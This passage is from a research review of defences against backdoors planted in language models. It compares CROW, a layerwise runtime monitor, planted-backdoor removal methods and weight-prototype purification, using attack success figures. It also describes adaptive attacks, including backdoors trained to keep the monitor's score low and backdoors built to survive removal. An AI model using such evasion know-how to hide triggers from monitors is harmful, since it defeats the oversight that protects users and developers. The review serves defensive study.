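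| Consistency across the layers, no perturbation | 48.97% |
| Full CROW | 19.63% |

These results give the explanation some support. Penalising inconsistency at the embeddings alone did no better than plain fine-tuning, so the useful part of the penalty must act deeper in the model. Applying the penalty across the layers roughly halved the ASR, even without a perturbation. Consistency on clean prompts therefore carries over to some triggered prompts, although this isn't guaranteed. Adding the perturbation more than halved the ASR again, as expected if the model also needs to be consistent away from the clean prompts.

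The table has no result for a model trained to give the right answers from perturbed embeddings without the consistency loss. The drop from 48.97% to 19.63% could therefore come from more consistent layers or simply from training on perturbed embeddings. All the figures also come from one backdoor in one model.

The test that replaced cosine similarity with KL divergence provides little evidence about either measure. KL divergence removed the code-injection backdoor completely, but fine-tuning alone nearly removes it. Otherwise, the result might suggest that the particular geometry in the amplification argument doesn't matter much. That argument relies on distances and angles between hidden states, and some of this geometry is lost when a hidden state is converted into a probability distribution, normally with the softmax function. For example, adding the same number to every coordinate leaves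 the distribution unchanged, although making the vector longer usually changes it.

### What triggers do inside a model

The explanation also assumes that a trigger makes a model's layers behave abnormally. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives an independent reason to doubt this. The paper studies the Gaperon models, whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes these models switch from English to French or German.

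To find where this happens, they ran prompts containing fake triggers the same length as the real one and replaced one component's output with its output for the real trigger. If this made the French or German continuation much more probable, the component carried information about the trigger. They applied the method to whole layers and to attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Trigger information formed within the first 7.5–25% of the layers.

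Lasnier and colleagues then compared the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most when the prompt was naturally in French or German. Depending on the model and language, the two lists shared three to six heads, whereas chance would give almost no overlap. Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. It had little effect on French in the two larger models. They attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data.

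These backdoors work partly through mechanisms the model already has, so Lasnier and colleagues conclude that defences which look for abnormal activations may miss them. CROW may have a related problem, because if the trigger only needs to switch on an ordinary ability, the layers that carry out the target behaviour may do nothing unusual, and suppressing what they do could damage that ability. This might help explain why refusals were harder for CROW to remove than insults, since a chat model can already refuse requests. However, Lasnier and colleagues did not measure consistency between layers, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. Backdoors planted by brief fine-tuning could also differ from those learned in pretraining.

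Better evidence that triggers do disturb the layers comes from three of CROW's four authors, so it isn't independent. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built a monitor that measures how much each layer changes the hidden state of the prompt's last token:

$$\delta_l = h_{l+1}-h_l \qquad\qquad s_l = \left\lVert\frac{\delta_l-\mu_l}{\sigma_l}\right\rVert$$

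In this formula $\delta_l$ is the change made by one layer, unlike the trigger's effect $\delta^{(l)}$ above. The mean $\mu_l$ and standard deviation $\sigma_l$ of each coordinate come from 200 clean prompts. The monitor combines the scores from all layers and blocks the prompt if the result is unusually high. On Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the average ASR from nearly 100% to below 1%, but it also blocked about 15% of clean prompts.

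But CROW penalises a slightly different mark. Min, Pham and Sun compared 16 signals on Llama-3-8B, including cosine similarity, and found that the layer differences best separated triggered prompts from clean ones. The most informative changes were in coordinates that hardly vary on clean prompts, and cosine similarity is poor at detecting these changes. Suppose a hidden state has norm 10, and a coordinate whose standard deviation is 0.01 shifts by 0.1 at right angles to the vector. The shift is ten standard deviations, but the cosine similarity falls only from 1 to 0.99995, so the consistency loss would barely penalise it.

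The mark also appears in different places. The CROW paper reported the disruption in early to middle layers, whereas the monitor's scores were on average most informative in the last third of the layers in all four models tested. The later location is compatible with the finding that trigger information forms early, because a model could recognise the trigger in its first few layers with little visible change, then change its hidden states much more when it prepares the response. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, most of the heads that mattered for the triggers were in the upper third of the network.

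If so, CROW's penalty may miss much of the response. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the layers after the middle of the network, except the last few, change the hidden state much less relative to the hidden state's length. In a model with this pattern, the consistency loss would mostly penalise the early layers and the last few. That might interfere with recognising a trigger, but it would also interfere with those layers' ordinary work.

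Large layer changes aren't specific to backdoors either. In models without a backdoor, the same monitor flagged between 27% (Llama-3-8B) and 92% (Qwen2.5-14B) of plainly worded harmful requests. Many unusual prompts evidently produce unusual changes, so a defence that discourages these changes may affect the model's response to all such prompts.

### CROW as strong fine-tuning

A simpler explanation is that CROW changes the weights more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Clean examples leave ordinary fine-tuning little loss to reduce, but the consistency loss is substantial even on clean prompts, so it keeps changing the weights. The ordinary loss preserves the model's answers to clean prompts but does not preserve the backdoor. On this view, consistency is mainly a way of disturbing the weights, and another penalty that is large on clean prompts might work just as well.

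Several results fit this explanation. CROW made the answers of all 15 refusal models worse, which suggests that it disturbs more than the backdoor. KL divergence worked as well as cosine similarity on the one backdoor where Min and colleagues compared them. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, Casper and colleagues found that latent adversarial training made models more likely to forget planted triggers in some cases. This method perturbs a model's hidden states and trains it to behave well anyway, without any consistency loss. In the later tests on Llama-3-8B by Min, Pham and Sun, CROW did only slightly better than fine-tuning, with an average ASR of 16.2% compared with 19.3%.

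Those later tests may have used a different loss, however. The paper says CROW penalises differences between the fine-tuned model's hidden states and the original model's, whereas the CROW paper penalises differences between consecutive layers of one model. The amplification argument applies only to a penalty between layers. A penalty for moving away from the original model would keep the repaired model close to the backdoored one, so the description may be a mistake.

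The component tests don't distinguish between the two explanations. Enforcing consistency across all the layers lowered the ASR far more than enforcing it only at the embeddings, as the amplification argument predicts. But penalising every layer probably also moves the weights further than penalising one point, so the rival explanation predicts the same result.

A better experiment would compare CROW with training that is equally disruptive but doesn't reward consistency. Researchers could train two copies of the same backdoored model on the same 100 examples, one with CROW and the other to answer correctly from perturbed embeddings. They would adjust the learning rate until both copies had lost the same amount of answer quality, then compare the ASRs. If both fell to about 20%, consistency would explain little of CROW's success. If only CROW's fell, they could check the amplification argument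 directly by inserting the trigger and measuring how its effect on the hidden states grows from layer to layer before and after the repair.

The untested adaptive attack could also help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would add the consistency loss to the training that plants a backdoor, then run CROW on that backdoor and on an ordinary one. If CROW works by suppressing abrupt changes, it should be much less effective against the backdoor trained for consistency. If it works by disturbing the weights, it should remove both about equally well.

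Backdoors of this kind seem possible to build. Min, Pham and Sun tested their monitor against insult backdoors trained on Llama-3-8B with an extra penalty on the monitor's score for triggered prompts. At the strongest setting, the VPI attack had an ASR of 76.5% with the monitor running, compared with zero for the ordinary version. The BadNets attack reached only 16.5% and Sleeper 4.0%, so hiding the changes in every layer was much harder for some triggers than for others.

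## Planting a known backdoor and removing it again

A planted backdoor resembles the attack more closely than CROW's artificial disturbance does. The defender chooses a trigger and a response, trains the model to give that response when the trigger appears, and then trains it to answer normally even when the trigger is in the prompt. The defender can check that the planted backdoor is gone, and hopes that the same training also removed the unknown one.

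Write $d(x)$ for a prompt with the planted trigger, $y^*$ for the planted response and $y$ for the normal answer. The two rounds of training minimise

$$-\sum \log P(y^*\mid d(x);\theta) \qquad\text{and then}\qquad -\sum \log P(y\mid d(x);\theta)$$

The second round pairs the same prompts with different answers, so it directly contradicts the first. Unlike in clean fine-tuning, the loss starts high, and training has to undo a working backdoor.

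Whether this also affects the unknown backdoor depends on which part of the model changes. Suppose a backdoor consists of a recogniser, which detects the trigger, and a switch, which changes the model's behaviour. If both backdoors use the same switch, disabling it stops both. But training could reduce the loss just as much by making the model stop recognising the planted trigger, which would leave the unknown backdoor intact.

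Sharing can also be partial. In the earlier toy example, the unknown trigger adds 6 points to the target answer's score, and ordinary evidence adds 4 to the right answer's. If 3 of the trigger's 6 points come from a shared part that the removal disables, the right answer wins by 4 to 3. If only 1 point comes from that part, the target answer still wins by 5 to 4.

### Earlier defences that learned a stand-in

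Two older defences search for something that acts like the trigger. One of them, BEEAR (2024), searches the hidden states. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes how BEEAR works against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. BEEAR adjusts a shift in the hidden states at one layer until the model begins its answers with "Sure", and alternates this search with training the model to refuse despite the shift.

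SANDE, which Haoran Li and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, places its stand-in for the trigger in the input. It trains an artificial prompt to reproduce the target behaviour, then trains the model to answer normally when that prompt is present. Both methods need some knowledge of the target behaviour, since they search for whatever produces it. Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* that a defender using SANDE has to know the specific output the attacker wants.

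PDB, also from 2024, plants a backdoor but keeps it. During training, the defender teaches the model to give altered labels whenever a secret defensive trigger is present. The defender later adds this trigger to every input and converts the labels back. The defensive trigger is meant to suppress the attacker's trigger.

### Locphylax: overwriting the attacker's response

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, propose Locphylax, which works on a finished model and needs a clean sample of the training data. Lin and colleagues presented it at the ACL conference on language processing in July 2026. The defender makes copies of the clean prompts with two triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and pairs both with the same neutral reply, "What can I say". The planting loss covers the clean data $D_c$ and both triggered sets:

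$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inj}} = \sum_{D_c}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{D_{1}}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{D_{2}}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual loss on an answer. A second loss pulls the two planted triggers together in the final layer. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the average final hidden states for the two triggers, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the mean squared distances of individual prompts from those averages. Lin and colleagues write the loss as four sums of distances, which simplify to

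$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}} = 2\left(V_1+V_2+\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2\right)$$

This loss is zero only when every prompt with a planted trigger ends in the same hidden state. Training multiplies it by a power of ten, so that the two losses start at similar sizes, and adds it to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inj}}$. For example, if $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inj}}$ starts at 2.3 and this loss at 450, the multiplier is 0.01.

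The recovery stage then trains the model to give normal answers to both clean prompts and prompts with triggers. The defender can only include the planted triggers, although the paper describes the triggered prompts as containing "any potential triggers".

Between planting and recovery, the attacker's trigger can produce the planted backdoor's reply, an effect Lin and colleagues call "answer overwriting". In one example, a Llama-3-8B model with the trigger "Current year 2024" labelled a film review "Aha, negative", where "Aha" was the attacker's target behaviour. After planting, the same prompt produced "What can I say?", although no training example had paired the attacker's trigger with that reply. After recovery, the model answered "Negative".

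They tested three kinds of trigger on SST-2 movie reviews: the token "cf", the phrase about 2024, and a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*. These are the averages, with ASR first and clean accuracy second:

| Model | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | PDB | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.60% / 93.45% | 41.47% / 93.77% | 39.87% / 89.66% | 5.88% / 94.59% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.98% / 95.10% | 90.29% / 95.67% | 18.13% / 94.20% | 2.92% / 95.43% |
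| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.33% / 94.27% | 89.58% / 94.73% | 39.00% / 94.50% | 4.42% / 94.38% |

Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were slightly higher after the repair than before. Locphylax also worked on backdoors created by editing weights directly or by poisoning human ratings, with ASRs no higher than 8.25%. It did worse against a grammatical trigger that made Llama-3-8B comply with harmful requests, where 23.07% of attacks still succeeded. One possible reason is that both planted triggers are inserted strings, which have little in common with a sentence structure.

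Lin and colleagues support their explanation with plots of hidden states. Prompts with the attacker's trigger and prompts with the planted triggers have similar hidden states in the final layer, though they follow different paths through the middle layers. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the final hidden state determines the next token, so prompts that lead to the same reply should have similar final states whatever happens in the earlier layers.

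They also disabled attention heads one at a time, which is more informative. In a model backdoored through human ratings, disabling a head in layer 5 lowered the attack's success by 97.0% on average before planting, but by only 22.1% afterwards. For layer 7, the figure rose from 18.9% to 96.0%. Planting may therefore move the attacker's backdoor onto a new route, so any sharing between the two backdoors might be a result of the defence rather than something that was already there. However, the paper does not make clear which reply counts as a success after planting, and that affects what these figures mean.

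### MB-Defense: planting during training

Kim and Lee's method, MB-Defense, has to start before the model is finished. They consider a developer who is about to train a model on Alpaca, 20% of which an attacker has poisoned. The developer plants four triggers ("mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt"), each in another 1% of the examples, and pairs each trigger with its own response, a string of random words such as "Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron". The model then learns the attacker's backdoor and the planted ones in the same training run.

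The second stage uses 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to read. Adding each of the four triggers to every example gives 512 combinations. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(x,y)-\lambda R, \qquad R=\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d\mid x_d)}\right)$$

$\text{CE}(x,y)$ is the ordinary loss on the clean example, and $x_d$ is the prompt with a planted trigger. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to a whole answer, $y_d$ is the planted response, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The term $R$ makes the normal answer more likely relative to the planted response, so training with this loss pushes the probability of the normal answer up and that of the planted response down.

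As printed, the formula gives almost no gradient for training when the planted backdoor is strong, because the ratio is then almost zero and $R$ stays flat near $-0.69$. Losses of this kind usually take the logarithm of the ratio, which avoids the problem, so the formula may be a misprint.

Kim and Lee tested Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B with four triggers: the token "cf", an inserted sentence about a 3D movie, a grammatical pattern, and the style of text rewritten by GPT-4o. The target behaviour was either rudeness or refusal. Across the 16 combinations, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 35.8% and 96.3% before the defence and at most 3.7% afterwards. Fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples left the ASR above 80% in half of the cases.

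The repaired models were less useful. Qwen3-8B followed 90.4% of test instructions when Kim and Lee trained it on unpoisoned data, but between 76.6% and 88.9% after MB-Defense. Clean fine-tuning gave higher clean accuracy than MB-Defense in seven of the eight tests on this model. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the repaired model followed 69–79% of instructions that contained the attacker's trigger and 76–79% of those that did not, so the defence restored most of the normal behaviour as well as stopping the insults.

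Some evidence suggests that the backdoors mix during training. After the planting stage, the planted triggers sometimes made Qwen3-8B refuse, which was the attacker's target behaviour, and the attacker's trigger occasionally produced the planted strings of words. Training on all the backdoors together could encourage this mixing, so it may not happen when a defender plants one in a finished model.

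The number of planted triggers turned out to matter a great deal. These are the remaining ASRs for rudeness on Qwen3-1.7B:

| Planted triggers | "cf" | Grammar | Inserted sentence | GPT-4o style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

Kim and Lee suspect that six triggers teach the model a general rule that any odd pattern calls for a special response. But a milder form of that rule might also be why the defence works with four triggers, because a model that treats odd patterns alike can unlearn them together. The defence's success would then depend on whether the second stage undoes the rule.

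A defender might not notice the failure with six triggers. Clean accuracy was 65–69%, only slightly below the 66–72% with one trigger.

### The dummy backdoor: copying the attacker's aim

Iwahana and colleagues, at the Japanese company NTT and Tohoku University, use a single planted trigger, which they call a dummy backdoor. They assume the defender knows the attacker's target behaviour but not the trigger. If the attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests, the planted backdoor also makes it comply with them.

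For a finished model, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. Train the model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, together with 200 harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals.
2. Train it on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", this time paired with refusals.

Both steps use the ordinary next-token loss and LoRA. Together they took less than nine minutes on one GPU. A developer who controls training can instead mix the planted examples into the original dataset and do only the removal step afterwards.

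The main tests used three unknown triggers: a long random string, a Shakespearean style and a grammatical pattern. The figures below give the ASR and then the MT-Bench score for finished models, before and after the repair.

| Model and trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, string | 83.84% / 5.30 | 1.01% / 5.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, style | 92.93% / 5.21 | 7.07% / 5.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, grammar | 77.78% / 5.04 | 2.02% / 5.19 |
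| Qwen2.5-7B, string | 84.85% / 5.22 | 1.01% / 5.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, style | 87.88% / 5.05 | 3.03% / 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 74.75% / 5.16 | 1.01% / 5.34 |
| Mistral-7B, string | 77.78% / 4.63 | 0.00% / 4.04 |
| Mistral-7B, style | 86.87% / 4.58 | 1.01% / 4.04 |
| Mistral-7B, grammar | 54.55% / 4.60 | 0.00% / 4.16 |

Each test used 99 prompts, so 1.01% is a single success. Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of usefulness. That is a fair description of the results for Llama and Qwen, but Mistral lost about half a point every time. When they planted the dummy backdoor during the original training, Mistral's quality hardly changed. This version of the method also removed three unknown backdoors at once, and it worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

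One control tested whether training a model to refuse harmful requests is enough by itself. Training Llama on harmful requests paired with refusals, without planting a known backdoor, left attack success rates (ASRs) of 57.58% for the string trigger, 87.88% for the style trigger and 24.24% for the grammar trigger. BEEAR reduced the ASR for the string trigger to 8.08%, but the model's MT-Bench score fell to 1.59, and 58.59% of attacks with the style trigger still worked.

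The paper doesn't report what happens if the defender skips planting and only trains the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic". This alone might weaken the attacker's backdoor, which evidently responded to odd strings other than its own trigger. Before any planting, the Llama model with the random-string backdoor complied with 33.33% of harmful requests containing "BadMagic", compared with 5.05% of those without any trigger.

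A test with school-level maths problems shows more clearly that the method can restore correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 2.0% of problems correctly when they contained the attacker's trigger. After Iwahana and colleagues removed the dummy backdoor, that figure rose to 70.5%, close to the 72.0% on problems without a trigger. Mistral's accuracy on problems with the trigger rose from 0.5% to 46.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary problems fell from 53.5% to 45.5%.

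The three defences make different demands:

| Defence | When it acts | Planted response | Knowledge of the target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locphylax | On a finished model | One neutral phrase | Not required |
| MB-Defense | From instruction training onwards | Random words | Not required |
| Dummy backdoor | At either stage | The suspected target behaviour | Required |

### Using planted backdoors to measure the weights

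Two related defences plant backdoors to learn what backdoors have in common. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same group as LETHE, describes one of them, ProtoPurify. The defender trains many pairs of models from the base model. One model in each pair learns a known backdoor, and the other trains on the same data without it. The defender subtracts the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's to get a "backdoor vector", $v=\theta_b-\theta_c$, then averages these vectors into a prototype.

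ProtoPurify then compares the prototype with the suspect model's own changes from the base model. It splits each matrix of changes $\Delta W$ into simple components and measures how strongly each one matches the corresponding part of the prototype, $\Delta P$:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \lambda_i\, a_i b_i^\top, \qquad c_i=\left|\langle \Delta P,\; a_i b_i^\top\rangle\right|$$

If $c_i$ is unusually high, the defence multiplies $\lambda_i$ by $1-\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0.9 and 1. It does not change the early layers. Once the prototypes exist, repairing a model takes five to ten minutes and requires no further training.

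On Llama-3-8B with SST-2, ProtoPurify reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the two-word CBA attack from 100% to 4.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.7% to 91.3%. The abstract says that the defence brings the ASR below 10%, but in the results table it is above 10% in 24 of the 40 classification tests and reaches 33.1% in the worst case. Prototypes from classification tasks also worked on chat models, leaving ASRs of 6.0% to 9.0%.

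Subtracting the clean model was essential. Without this step, ProtoPurify removed so much ordinary skill that clean accuracy on Emotion fell to 6.0% in the CBA test, compared with 90.2% with it.

Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim presented the other method at the ICLR conference in 2026. According to Iwahana and colleagues, it creates several synthetic backdoors, looks for channels in the model's feed-forward layers whose weights these backdoors change in consistent ways, and suppresses those channels.

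Like the planted-backdoor defences, both methods depend on different backdoors changing a model in similar ways. But they use known backdoors as samples to measure, and do not rely on unlearning one to remove another. Unlike Locphylax and the dummy backdoor, ProtoPurify also needs a trusted base model.

### Similarity between backdoors with the same aim

Iwahana and colleagues measured how similarly two triggers change a model's hidden states. For trigger $t$ and layer $l$, they averaged the change over 50 prompts:

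$$\text{TAC}_l(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big(h_l(\tau_t(x))-h_l(x)\Big)$$

Here $\tau_t(x)$ is the prompt with the trigger and $h_l$ is the last token's hidden state. They then took the cosine similarity between the averages for two triggers. In the middle and later layers, this was 0.8–1.0 for triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, and 0.6–0.8 for triggers of different kinds. All the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests.

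Triggers with the same target behaviour lead to similar answers, and this alone could make the hidden states similar. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues selected prompts on which two triggers led to clearly different answers. The hidden states were still highly similar, but only 4 of the 99 prompts met this condition.

They also compared the triggers with text from GCG, the kind of attack used earlier to test CROW on a model without a backdoor. On 16 prompts where all three methods gave nearly the same answer, the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the GCG attack. This is better evidence that the backdoors have something in common beyond their output, though 16 prompts is a small sample.

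Similar hidden states suggest a shared mechanism but don't prove that removing one backdoor will remove another. The removal experiments test that directly, and they worked well when the target behaviour was the same. Iwahana and colleagues then planted a backdoor that made models insult the user, while the unknown backdoor made them comply with harmful requests. Removing the insult backdoor had these effects on the unknown one:

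| Model | ASR before removal | ASR after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.80% | 61.62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.83% | 48.48% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.83% | 83.84% |

The planted backdoor's ASR fell to 2% or less in all three models, so a defender who checked only that backdoor would have thought the repair had worked. Iwahana and colleagues conclude that backdoors with different aims may share few internal mechanisms. But they didn't compare hidden states across aims, and the 34-point drop on Qwen suggests some overlap.

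### Removing one backdoor out of eight

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested many more combinations. They worked with six Llama, Qwen and Gaperon models that each had backdoors of four kinds:

- language: switch to French or to German
- sentiment: describe something positive or something negative
- fixed text: write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
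- case: write only in capitals or only in lower case

Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model on ordinary web text and inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples without changing the text that followed. They then measured the attack success rates of the other seven backdoors. As a control, they trained on similar text without any triggers. This left the backdoors working, so simple forgetting can't explain the results.

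In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor hardly affected it. Most of these effects worked in both directions. For example, removing the French backdoor also weakened the case backdoors.

The fixed-text backdoors were the main exception. They still worked almost every time after any of the other kinds was removed, although removing a fixed-text backdoor had some effect on the others. Even "BOB" and "ALICE" did not affect each other equally. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general change in behaviour does.

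The Gaperon results are closest to a real defender's situation, because these models already had their language backdoors from pretraining and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing the later lower-case backdoor also reduced the ASRs of the two language backdoors. So a backdoor planted after an attack can sometimes help remove an older one, even though the two have different aims. But the lower-case backdoor was one of several added later, and a defender would have had to choose it without seeing the results.

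To explain these patterns, Bouger and colleagues compared how much each removal changed each component of the model. For prompts that contain the trigger of backdoor $b$, let $\bar d_b^{(l)}$ be the average change in component $l$ after removing $b$ itself, and $\bar d_{b'}^{(l)}$ the average change after removing another backdoor, $b'$. Their measure, the Cross Activation Shift Distance, is

$$\text{CASD}=\sum_l\left|\bar d_{b'}^{(l)}-\bar d_b^{(l)}\right|$$

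A small distance means that the two removals changed the same components by similar amounts. Smaller distances went with lower ASRs, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in Gaperon. The ASR also tended to stay high until the distance fell below some threshold, then drop sharply, much as the toy example predicts when the trigger's remaining effect falls below that of ordinary evidence.

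This correlation does not establish the cause. Once backdoor $b$ stops working, the model processes its trigger more like ordinary text, whichever training caused the change. The model's hidden states should then look more like those after a direct removal, and the distance will fall because the attack has failed. Measuring the distance also requires the trigger, which a defender doesn't know, so a defender can't use it to predict whether a removal will carry over.

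Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the carry-over could also have occurred because the model learned to ignore sequences of three rare words, since all eight triggers had this form. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-text backdoors had triggers of the same form and survived. They also tested replacing the trigger for positive sentiment with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably affected the French one, but removing the French one hardly affected the emoji one. These two backdoors influenced each other only weakly even with similar triggers, so the test provides little evidence of how much the form of the trigger matters.

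### Features that several backdoors use

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, report wider sharing. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (about 65,000 features for Qwen3-8B). They ran the same triggered prompts through the original model and a backdoored one, and listed the ten features that differed most between the two.

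They made such lists for three backdoors with different aims: harmful compliance, a message that the user is being watched, and a lock that makes the model useless without a password. Five features appeared in at least two of the lists, which would be extremely unlikely by chance. However, they compared against the original model, so features that almost any fine-tuning changes could also appear in several lists.

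To test whether these features matter, Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed them one at a time, including in models with backdoors they hadn't used to find the features. The reductions in ASR for two of the features show how uneven the sharing is:

| Backdoor | Suppressing feature 33881 | Suppressing feature 25828 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 98 | 89 |
| "Watching you" message | 8 | 97 |
| Refusal | 44 | 100 |
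| Harmful advice for one country | 79 | 81 |
| Wrong sentiment label, fine-tuned | 96 | 0 |
| Wrong sentiment label, weight edit | 42 | 5 |

Every backdoor in the table depended on at least one of the two features to some degree, but neither feature controlled all of them. The results support partial overlap between backdoors better than a single shared mechanism. Mahmoud and colleagues also say the shared features are not universal, and they report weaker results for edited weights and some refusals.

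They also blocked the shared features while a model trained on poisoned data. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the ASR for harmful compliance from 95.00% to 3.03%, and for the wrong sentiment label from 100% to 8.57%. On Gemma-3-4B, the ASR for the country backdoor fell only from 32.32% to 29.20%. This defence acts while the backdoor is forming, so these results don't show that removing one finished backdoor will disable another.

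### What a defender has to guess

The evidence that removing a planted backdoor also removes an unknown one is strongest when both have the same aim. In every model that Iwahana and colleagues tested, this worked even when one trigger was a word and the other a style or grammatical pattern. When the aims differ, the results are mixed. Removal sometimes works across aims, as between language and case, but it barely does between insults and harmful compliance.

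Locphylax and MB-Defense seem to contradict this, because both work even though their planted responses have nothing to do with the attacker's aim. The choice of prompts may explain the difference. The attacker's and defender's examples both came from Alpaca in the MB-Defense tests, and both were movie reviews in the main Locphylax tests. The recovery stage therefore taught the model the right answer to the kind of prompt the attacker had targeted. In the failed test with insults, the defender's prompts were ordinary questions, so the removal never taught the model to refuse a harmful request that contained an odd string.

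If this is right, a defender needs to guess which prompts the backdoor affects and how the model should answer them, but the exact target behaviour matters less. Researchers could test this by planting a neutral phrase on harmful requests and then restoring the refusals. They would also need to plant it after the attack, as Locphylax does, because Iwahana and colleagues only trained the two backdoors together in their test with insults. Matching the prompts isn't always enough, though. All eight backdoors tested by Bouger and colleagues acted on the same kind of web text, but the fixed-text ones survived the removal of the others.

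Fixed text matters in practice because an attacker may want the model to output a particular line of code or a link to a particular website. The dummy backdoor reduced the ASR for a fixed insult on Mistral from 100% to 1.5%, but both backdoors in that test produced the same words, "You are stupid". A defender who knows only that the attacker wants some fixed sentence would not know which words to plant. The uneven results for "BOB" and "ALICE" suggest that planting a different sentence may not be enough.

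The defender's task is easier when the model has a narrow use. For a film review classifier, the defender can plant triggers in film reviews and then restore the correct labels. For a general chat model, Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different aims and removing them together. They warn that this could require more computation and reduce answer quality. Given the MB-Defense result with six triggers, planting too many backdoors could also leave the attacker's backdoor working.

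An attacker who expects this defence could also try to build a backdoor that shares as little as possible with the ones a defender is likely to plant. Iwahana and colleagues did not test such an attack. They point out that the attacker doesn't control the removal, and that a defender who receives a finished model plants the dummy backdoor only after the attacker has delivered the model. But an attacker can make a backdoor unusual without knowing the planted trigger. Bouger and colleagues warn that their findings could help an attacker do this by showing which backdoors survive when others are removed.

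## How the defences fare in other researchers' tests

Most of the results so far come from the people who designed each defence. CROW has had more outside attention, with tests in five later papers. Three of these come from groups that share no members with CROW's. Iwahana and colleagues compared CROW with their dummy backdoor, and Das and colleagues ran it on backdoors that bias a model's opinions. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, compared it with their own pruning method. The other two papers share authors with CROW. Yige Li, who co-wrote CROW, also co-wrote *LoRA-Patch* with Huo and colleagues. Min, Pham and Sun, three of CROW's four authors, also built the monitor that scores changes between layers.

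The table gives averages from four of these papers. Each average covers between 3 and 14 backdoors. "Harmful compliance" means the trigger makes the model carry out harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

| Paper | Model | Target behaviour | α | ASR before → after | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwahana and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful compliance | 10 | 84.85% → 81.15% | MT-Bench 5.18 → 5.12 |
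| Huo and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Harmful compliance | 5.5 | 76.77% → 74.55% | Maths 72.27% → 69.60% |
| Huo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful compliance | 5.5 | 73.74% → 71.72% | Maths 70.60% → 70.40% |
| Huo and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Harmful compliance | 5.5 | 78.18% → 78.59% | Maths 59.68% → 56.69% |
| Li, Han and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Harmful compliance | Default | 82.36% → 52.43% | MT-Bench 6.38 → 6.42 |
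| Li, Han and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful compliance | Default | 81.08% → 56.89% | MT-Bench 7.89 → 7.59 |
| Li, Han and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Harmful compliance | Default | 30.01% → 17.60% | MT-Bench 8.33 → 8.06 |
| Li, Han and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful compliance | Default | 67.92% → 48.75% | MT-Bench 8.23 → 8.03 |
| Li, Han and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Harmful compliance | Default | 64.55% → 47.33% | MT-Bench 7.27 → 7.13 |
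| Min, Pham and Sun | Llama-3-8B | Insults and refusals | Not given | 97.5% → 16.2% | 24.2% of answers incoherent afterwards |
| Min, Pham and Sun | Qwen2.5-7B | Insults and refusals | Not given | 99.6% → 74.3% | 3.6% incoherent afterwards |
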